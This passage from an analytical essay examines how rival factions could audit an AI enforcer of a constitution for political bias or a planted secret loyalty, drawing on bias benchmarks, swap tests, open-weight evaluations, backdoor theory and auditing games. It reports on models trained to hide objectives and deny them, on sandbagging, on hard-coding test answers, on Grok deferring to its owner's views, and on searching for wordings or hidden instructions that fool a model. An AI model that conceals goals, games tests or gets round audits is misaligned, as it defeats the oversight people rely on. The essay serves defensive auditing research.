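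Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as roughly equal. It ran its own models with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result, so the ranking doesn't compare the underlying models on equal terms. An enforcer's score would also apply only to the prompt that the testers used.

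Anthropic wrote this test and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. The company had a reason to want a good score, since Fortune (2025) reports that it published the results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". But Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it checked the results with other graders. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

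The 92% agreement partly reflects chance, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who usually gave that verdict would often agree by chance. Anthropic also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 it was 0.55. If that figure comes from the same comparison as the 92%, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82% of pairs. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a manual check, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

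*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine newer models as graders, partly on Anthropic's pairs. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as repeating the question or adding a random string of characters, changed 2–9% of their verdicts on average. The researchers chose items likely to leave graders uncertain, so the rate on ordinary items is probably lower. Even so, a gap of one or two points between models on a test like Anthropic's means very little.

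Newer results from the developers add little detail. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says only that the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

People may also disagree with the automated graders. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, who asked Americans to judge models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. The slant may not be real, but citizens who see one will be reluctant to accept the enforcer's rulings. The right score is also unclear. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether a model in the exact middle of a political compass would be neutral or just biased towards centrism. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition.

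The larger problem for Blue and Green is that these tests measure how a model talks about politics. A model could write equally good essays for both factions and still approve too many of Blue's decrees. The factions would do better to test it on decrees, using cases they wrote together. Anthropic gives each topic equal weight in its average, but one ruling that postpones an election matters more to the factions than fifty about road repairs.

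### Whether models interpret legal texts consistently

The enforcer can be unreliable without favoring either faction. If its ruling depends on the wording of the question, whoever writes the question has power over the result.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of this problem in older models. The researchers gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers leaks from an "internal source". The researchers worded the question of whether she was covered in nine ways, including "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and whether the model disagreed that she was covered. The answer stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Someone with a stake in the outcome could keep rewording the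 question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

That result overstates the problem for an enforcer built today. Most of the models were small or had little training after pre-training, and three of them gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered, were confusing even for people. GPT-4, the most heavily trained model in the study, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes of wording.

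However, GPT-5's answers in that study still matched human judgments poorly. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article that opposes using models as judges, calls inconsistent results a "reliability gap" and doubt over whether a method measures what its users claim an "epistemic gap". A model that always gives the same wrong answer has closed only the reliability gap. In the paint case, GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the sculptor, while only 17% of the people surveyed thought her policy covered her.

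*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that supposedly irrelevant changes to the system prompt and to the labels on the answer scale significantly affected whether models judged that somebody had broken a rule. The rule's text and purpose still reliably influenced the models' judgments, but an enforcer's operator could influence borderline rulings with an edit that looked harmless. The factions should therefore freeze the wording before testing begins.

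An enforcer would also hear arguments from both factions, and some models change their verdicts too easily when challenged. In *Jagged Judges*, scripted objections changed the graders' verdicts 25–71% of the time overall, though one type of objection changed only about 2% of them on one task. One effective script claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. When another model argued with the graders for ten turns and adapted its objections to their replies, the verdicts changed 62–91% of the time. Where the correct answer was known, far more verdicts changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

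A good judge should respond to good arguments, so changing a ruling isn't always a fault. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which used hard legal questions from real cases, suggests that larger models resist persuasion when they have formed their own view, whereas smaller ones seem to resist because they have difficulty weighing the arguments. A faction that could reply indefinitely might wear the enforcer down, so Blue and Green could give each side one submission of fixed length. They could also test the enforcer with the submissions in both orders.

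Human judges are an imperfect standard for comparison. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that professional judges had also decided in the same experiment. They varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Ignoring sympathy is close to the symmetry the factions want, so the model did better than the judges in this respect. Posner doubts that such a rigid judge is desirable. In a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, he said he would rather leave close calls to a person, whose choice others could then dispute.

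### A swap test

Suppose Blue and Green write 1,000 disputes about emergency decrees together. A tester gives each dispute to the enforcer twice, once with Blue as the government and once with Green, and changes nothing else. The ruling is the same both times in 940 disputes and changes with the names in the other 60. In 40 of those 60, the enforcer favours Blue, approving the decree when Blue issues it and blocking it when Green does. In the other 20 it favours Green.

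Green wants to know whether this split could be luck. If the enforcer had no lean, each of the 60 changed rulings would be equally likely to favour either faction, like a coin toss. The calculation leaves out the 940 unchanged rulings because they don't show which way the enforcer leans. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, and the chance of 40 or more is about 0.7%. A lean towards Green would have been just as worrying, so the tester doubles this to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction. This calculation, called a sign test, gives a p-value of about 0.013. A split this uneven would be rare without a lean, so Green has good reason to believe that the enforcer leans towards Blue.

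The test doesn't show that the names caused all 60 changes. Graders in *Jagged Judges* changed 2–9% of their verdicts when nothing relevant had changed, and 60 in 1,000 is 6%. The tester should therefore run each dispute twice with the same names. If that also produces about 60 changes, most of the original 60 are probably noise. But noise should favour each faction about equally often, so it doesn't explain why 40 went to Blue.

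The p-value could be misleading if the 1,000 disputes were slight variations on 20 stories. The enforcer might then repeat the same mistake many times, and the 60 changes would be much weaker evidence than 60 separate ones. It could also be misleading if Green ran the test on twenty different subjects and publicised only the worst result, because one subject in twenty would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 by luck. The factions can prevent this by choosing the disputes and the threshold before they begin.

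A small lean is easy to miss. If 33 of the 60 changes had favoured Blue and 27 had favoured Green, the difference could easily have been luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 55 to 45 at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a tester would need about 780 changed rulings, or about 13,000 disputes at the same rate of change. Asking a model 26,000 questions is affordable, but writing 13,000 realistic disputes that both factions accept is a lot of work.

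An equal split can also favor one faction if some disputes matter more than others. The changes could split 30 to 30, with Blue winning the disputes about elections and Green winning those about bridges. The factions should therefore test the most important kinds of dispute separately. Green would want to run those tests on its own copy of the model, where Blue's operators could not interfere.

### How much a clean record is worth

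Suppose that the developers fix the enforcer and the factions run 3,000 new tests, in which it makes no mistakes. The factions can then say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. If the enforcer failed in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of 3,000 correct rulings in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. When there are no mistakes, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

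At 500 rulings a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one bad ruling every two years. That might be tolerable if the bad rulings were spread at random among cases about floods and bridges, but the figure is an average over cases like those in the test. Suppose that only three of the 3,000 tests concerned a decree issued in the week before a close election. The enforcer got all three right, but at the same level of confidence, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 63%.

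Blue and Green can improve on this by writing 3,000 tests about election-week decrees alone. But they can't write tests for situations that nobody has imagined, and many of those will arise under a constitution meant to last for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The calculation also assumes that the enforcer behaves the same way in tests as in use, which would be false of a model trained to help Blue only when a real election was at stake.

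## What published weights let rivals check

If the factions published the enforcer's weights, Green could settle some of these doubts by downloading the weights and running its own copy.

Published weights let Green test the model on its own computers, where nobody else sees the questions. If Green had to send its test cases to an operator's server, the operator could recognise them, because a thousand near-identical decrees with the names swapped look nothing like ordinary business. A dishonest operator could then pass them to a well-behaved model and return its answers. Green can also make a test hard for the model to recognise by setting the date to the week before an election and attaching realistic polls and satellite photographs. A model loyal to Blue might still notice something odd, but nobody can train it on cases that Green has kept secret.

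The copy also stays the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no earlier version to return to and no public list of changes. If Green saves the enforcer's weights in January, it can still query that version in June.

Green can also use its copy to check real rulings, if the operator publishes the prompt and evidence behind each one. Green gives its copy the same material and, because models usually choose their words with some randomness, runs a disputed case 200 times. Suppose the copy blocks the decree 196 times and approves it four times. If the public enforcer approved that decree, it could be chance, since the copy approves it 2% of the time. If the enforcer approved three such decrees out of three, the probability of that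 happening by chance would be about eight in a million, and Green could reasonably demand an explanation. Green still wouldn't know whether Blue had swapped the model, edited the prompt or shown the enforcer different evidence. Matching rulings also can't prove that the operator runs the published model, because proving that takes cryptographic methods.

The weights also give Green white-box access, so it can watch and alter the model's internal activity while the model works on a case. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes doing this to an open model in the Chinese Qwen family. When the researchers asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the original model refused to answer, while the altered one gave what the paper calls a balanced reply. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes, which read internal activity for signs of deception, partly on questions about China that models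 tend to censor. Both methods need more access than a chat window provides, and even with that access, a deliberately hidden loyalty is harder to uncover.

### What the weights leave out

People often call a model "open source" when its developer has published only the weights. The factions could publish at least four things, and Green would learn something different from each.

| Published item | What Green can do with it | What Green still can't tell |
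|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, test and examine a copy | What the model will do in cases nobody has tried |
| Source code for training | Read how the developers meant to train the model | Whether they ran that code, and on what data |
| Training data | Search the worked rulings for slanted examples | Whether the set is complete, or whether a harmless-looking example has a hidden effect |
| The full running system, including the prompt, filters and links to the treasury | Reproduce a ruling from the evidence to the payment order | Whether the operator runs the same system |

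The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the weights of several models. Outsiders would also need the training data to recreate them from scratch, so Hartford's personal essay *the demonization of deepseek* goes too far in praising the company for letting anyone do so. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained one base model on web pages and e-books, but outsiders would need the documents themselves. DeepSeek adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says it did not include on purpose. So even an honest developer may not know everything that went into its model.

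Source code is much easier to check than weights. If one line of a program approved every decree from Blue, a competent programmer who reached that line could see what it did. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast the readable parts of an AI system with the trained parts, whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspection alone. The readable parts of a typical system, which they represent with 48 open-source projects, come to about 392 million lines of code. Reading them at one line per second would take twelve years.

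At the same speed, reading a model with 70 billion weights would take about 2,200 years. The reader would learn almost nothing, because the effect of each weight depends on the values of many others. Training would spread the thirty-day limit on decrees across many weights that also help the model with other work, such as understanding a flood report. It would spread a loyalty to Blue in the same way. Researchers therefore have to run a model and study what it does.

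### How the United States examined DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek roughly as Green would test the enforcer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developer's own service.

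CAISI tested for political slant with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong writes that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2–3% of theirs.

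Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the slant must have come from the model and not from a filter in DeepSeek's service. The service does seem to have filters too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests that put 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek R1 through the company's API, the connection that outside programs use. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A tester who could use only the API would find it hard to separate the filter's effects from the model's, and so wouldn't know whether the slant would remain if the model ran on another server.

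CAISI also gave the models malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents that used the leading American models. This weakness could matter more in an enforcer than a political slant, since Blue could hide an instruction in the evidence for a decree.

CAISI had an interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The president's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the American government. Its key findings include a count of Chinese government narratives but not of American ones. Hartford objects that the report offers no evidence of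 a backdoor or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. He is right about CAISI's key findings, but benchmarks would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor.

Anyone with enough computing power can check CAISI's findings by questioning the same models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't establish that government regulation caused the censorship.

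Other academics have also found slants in models from outside China, which makes the American models a poor standard of neutrality. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in all of them, mostly suited to each provider's home audience. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and found significant differences over progressive values even among the American models.

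Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model may refuse all political requests, not just those that would embarrass one side. Like the test that swaps Blue and Green, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses a comparison. It measures how often models comply with requests about claims critical of China and with requests about harmless political claims. For ten of its nineteen models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the China-critical claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the China-critical claims (83%) than on the harmless ones (70%).

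### Later evaluations

CAISI has since examined several other open Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025 with a larger set of political questions. CAISI reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester working only in English would have missed most of the slant, so Blue and Green should test the enforcer in every language their citizens use.

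CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 measured ability, not censorship, but it shows why a rival would want its own tests. On DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Some of CAISI's tests are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating them.

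CAISI had the model's weights but still didn't know everything about the system in service. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says CAISI ran a compressed version of this Chinese model because that "seems to be" the version the developer serves to users. The assessment also warns that the developer's own service might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended. Green would need the operator to disclose details like these before it could conclude much from a difference between its copy and the public enforcer.

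The access was also one-sided. CAISI could download the Chinese models, but a Chinese institute could not download GPT-5 because OpenAI has not published its weights. For parts of the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI also used versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. If Blue's company built the enforcer and gave only Blue's auditors this kind of access, Green would have little reason to accept their report.

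### What no test can guarantee

CAISI knew roughly which subjects to ask about, but Green wouldn't know what triggers a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find, meaning roughly no test that a computer can finish in a realistic time. Like digital signatures, the proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

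If those assumptions hold, no practical detector can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, so Green can't treat a clean result as a guarantee. Retraining the model a little may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some of these backdoors survive further training.

But the theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The proof covers any classifier when testers can only question the model, but only a few simple kinds when they can also examine the weights, as Green could. It leaves open whether someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in a large language model whose weights are public. It also doesn't imply that all backdoors are undetectable, or that anyone has hidden one this way in a language model.

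An attacker who uses ordinary data poisoning may get much less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. The training process must have learned from those labels which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same process and learn the rule too. If Green had already caught the enforcer misbehaving many times, this would help it predict which other cases would set it off. But Green couldn't discover the backdoor this way, because it would have no labelled triggers to start from.

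### What publication costs

Blue can download the weights as easily as Green. Suppose the enforcer wrongly approves an unlawful decree for about one wording in a thousand, and that the wordings succeed or fail independently. Without a copy, Blue has to submit a wording it can't test first. With a copy, it can test 3,000 wordings in private, which gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and submit only that one. The factions might have tolerated an error rate of 0.1% when the errors fell at random, but Blue can now produce an error whenever it needs one.

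CAISI already automates a similar search. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, its software tried one hijacking attack after another on each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent this kind of search, since CAISI could run it on closed models too. But a closed model's operator can notice thousands of strange questions and cut off the sender. With its own copy of the model, Blue could search unobserved and use the model's internal activity to guide the search.

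Green's copy provides a partial remedy. If Blue submits an oddly worded decree, Green can restate it in plain language, run both versions and show that the approval depended on the wording. The factions could also require every decree to follow a fixed form, which would leave Blue fewer words to vary. But if they retrain the enforcer to remove the fault, they will have a new model to approve.

Other people can adapt a published enforcer for their own purposes, and the factions can't recall the file. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open model can get around its safeguards. Sometimes that is welcome, as when it removes censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not reproduce the original's censorship. CTGT tested only one pair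 of models, and it sells models made by the same general method. Albergotti adds that if people can remove censorship so easily, they can remove other guardrails too. A model that could only judge decrees would be little use to a criminal, but an enforcer built on a leading general model would have that model's other abilities. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks on software.

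A leading developer would lose bargaining power as well. While it alone has the best model, it can trade access for money or better terms in the constitution. Once it publishes the weights, its rivals have the model whether or not they keep their side of the deal. Albergotti mentions that Cursor, an American company, built a coding model on one that Moonshot had published. Between two states, this problem could prevent an agreement, because the stronger one would have to give up part of its lead before it received anything.

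Blue and Green could avoid most of these last two problems by fine-tuning a published model. They would lose some ability, but perhaps not much. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Being half a year behind seems to matter little for a system that reads decrees. The factions would still have to trust whoever trained the original model.

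### Publication or a secure room

Keeping the weights secret would not protect both factions equally, because the faction in office is well placed to copy the file or bribe a technician. If only Blue has a copy, it can search for weaknesses while Green can't test anything. Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except a secret key. A model has no separate key to hide, so publishing the weights does expose its weaknesses, but relying on one file staying secret for decades looks worse.

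Publishing the weights also lets opponents check the model separately and compare results. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made a similar point about AI advisers on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined computer scientists on the left and the right each using interpretability to find out what a model takes to be true, and getting the same answer. Because the two sides would rather disagree, their agreement would be good evidence that the answer is right, though today's methods can't read a model's beliefs that reliably.

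If the drawbacks of publishing the weights were too great, the factions could let inspectors examine them in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. Blue and Green would each send experts with their own test cases and tools, and the experts would leave with only the kinds of results that both sides had agreed to release. The developer would keep its lead, and nobody could leave with a copy of the weights.

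Green would learn less this way than from its own copy. The developer might record the test cases, or load a clean model for the visit. A handful of inspectors are easier to bribe or threaten than everyone who might download a public file. If both factions must agree to release a result, Blue can also suppress a bad one. The factions could reduce these risks by jointly buying the computers, letting either side announce any unequal treatment it found, and keeping the room open so that Green could rerun any disputed ruling the same day.

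Publication seems the better choice for Blue and Green, who can start from an open model. Two states that each want to protect a leading model may be able to agree only to inspections in a guarded room. Guards can stop inspectors from carrying out the weights, but not from remembering what they learned. For example, a Blue expert could find a phrase that fools the enforcer and memorise it.

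## Whether audits can find a secret loyalty

A swap test can expose an enforcer that leans towards Blue in everyday cases, but it might miss a secret loyalty that stays inactive in every case Green's experts think of. So whether they work on a downloaded copy or in a guarded room, the experts also have to question the model in less obvious ways, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In experiments, auditors using these methods have found many hidden behaviours, but they have also missed many and reported some in models that had none.

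### What would count as evidence

If the enforcer writes more warmly about Blue than about Green, that is weak evidence of loyalty, because models have preferences that nobody planted. A model trained on many friendly newspaper articles about Blue might write about it just as warmly as a secretly loyal one. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how models treat different countries, politicians and companies. The models' biases among companies reflected each company's industry and the reputation of its home region.

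A loyal employee treats the employer's interests as a reason to act, and as a stronger reason when the employer has more to lose. Auditors should therefore look for signs that the model gives one actor's interests more weight than those of actors similar in size, fame and politics. For example, they could write a series of decrees with equally weak legal grounds, in which Blue stands to gain nothing, then a road contract, then an election. They would then write the same series for Green and for an invented party. An enforcer that was merely fond of Blue would favour it by about the same amount throughout. If the enforcer approved more of Blue's decrees as Blue's stake grew, and did nothing similar for the other two, Green would have a serious argument that the enforcer was loyal to Blue.

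This only works if the auditors test for the right principal. Blue is the obvious suspect, but the AI could instead be loyal to the company that trained the original model, a foreign state or one ambitious minister.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users found something like this in Grok 4, which xAI had just released. When asked about divisive subjects, the model sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before it answered. Users could see this because Grok displayed its reasoning and searches. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his software blog, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive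 Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of Grok's 64 citations for one question about the conflict concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch found the same behaviour on other topics.

Grok did not search for Musk's views every time. It didn't do so when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit with a long answer that gave arguments for both sides. A tester who asked only one question, in one wording, could easily have missed the pattern.

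Grok's system prompt didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model turned to Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that the model had been trying to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company had already said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

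If xAI's account is right, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there deliberately. But outsiders could not confirm the account, because they had neither the weights nor the training data. The innocent explanation should also worry Blue and Green, because if Blue's company built the enforcer, the model might work this out and defer to Blue without anyone having planned it. Testers could check for this by telling the model in half of the runs that Green's company had built it.

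A deliberate loyalty would probably be harder to spot, since a saboteur would not want the model to display its searches on the screen. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases in medical settings and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

### How auditors search

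Asking a model about its loyalties is unlikely to work if somebody has trained it to deny them, so auditors try situations that the training may not have covered. In prefilling, they write the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden aim is", and let the model finish the sentence. They can also have it write the user's next message or continue a document that isn't a conversation, because a model that keeps a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in another role. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested ways of extracting secrets from models trained to keep them, including one that knew the user's gender. Prefilling techniques worked best in every setting. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

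Auditors search the training data because a planted loyalty has to come from somewhere, and people can read training examples but not weights. Green could pull out every fine-tuning example about an emergency and compare how the answers treat the two factions. The pre-training data is far too large for this. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, in a collection of 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker could plant a backdoor by supplying 287 million poisoned tokens, or about three in every million, even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text. They suggest that a search is more manageable when defenders know what behaviour to look for, as Green would. But some poisoned examples look harmless even to a judge that knows how the attack works, and Green can search only the data that the developer hands over.

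A probe computes a score from a model's internal activity, which at each point in a text is a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies each number by a separate weight and adds up the results. To train a probe for lying, an auditor records a model's activity while it gives true answers and while it gives false ones, then adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two. The auditor can then run the probe on the enforcer while it explains a ruling. Auditors hope that training a model to hide a loyalty changes what it writes but leaves a trace in its activity. However, a probe learns whatever distinguishes its examples, so if the false answers were usually longer, it might detect length instead of lying.

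To train a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a second neural network that rewrites the list of numbers as a sum of patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is at this point in the text. Training pushes nearly all the *f* values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. These features are often easier to understand than the original numbers. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. One might respond to floods and another to election campaigns. If the election feature became active while the enforcer was reading a decree about a bridge, an auditor would have reason to investigate. But the labels are interpretations, and the dictionary may not contain a feature for loyalty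 to Blue.

### The auditing games

To test these methods, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where their scoring was wrong. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Of the four teams that investigated, three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

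The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it isn't clear which mattered more. If it was mostly the data, publishing only the enforcer's weights would help Green less than the three-to-one result suggests.

Auditors did much worse in a later game led by the UK's AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and use probes. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperformers and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, they could also retrain the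 models, and they got two of the five right.

A probe had correctly raised suspicions about one underperformer, but similar probes also reacted to harmless habits such as the overuse of double negatives. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in a practice game, and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The people hiding the behaviour were also trying hard to win, as a saboteur would be. For Blue and Green, the false accusations are as worrying as the miss, because if auditors wrongly accused an honest enforcer, the faction that lost the last ruling would have an excuse to ignore the next one.

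### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't audit the same model again once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and built a much larger set of targets. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained all of them not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty, which appeared as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

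The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus document completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
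| Conversation plus writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were ways of questioning the model, and they helped only when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts. An agent that had to write its own prompts often didn't use the tools. When it had to write prompts for the document-completion tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its investigations.

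White-box tools helped with some models but not others. The researchers trained half the models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They used a weaker and a stronger method to teach models not to confess. With the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on both kinds. The conversation-trained models with the stronger method were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation with them by more than about two points.

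A tool could produce good evidence and still fail to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Changes meant to make a model honest often led it to confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

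Another model secretly opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 investigations of one version with conversation alone, and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features about AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. But two of the questioning tools did better on the same version, with 15 successes each.

Green's auditors would have a large advantage over this agent because they would already suspect that the enforcer serves Blue, whereas the agent had to think of the right behaviour from an almost unlimited range. They might also have a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. In other respects, AuditBench was easier than a real audit. The agent had ten guesses. All 56 models also had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the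 agent would have accused an honest model.

### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

All these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted, and a saboteur might plant them differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the method of planting matters. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with four white-box techniques.

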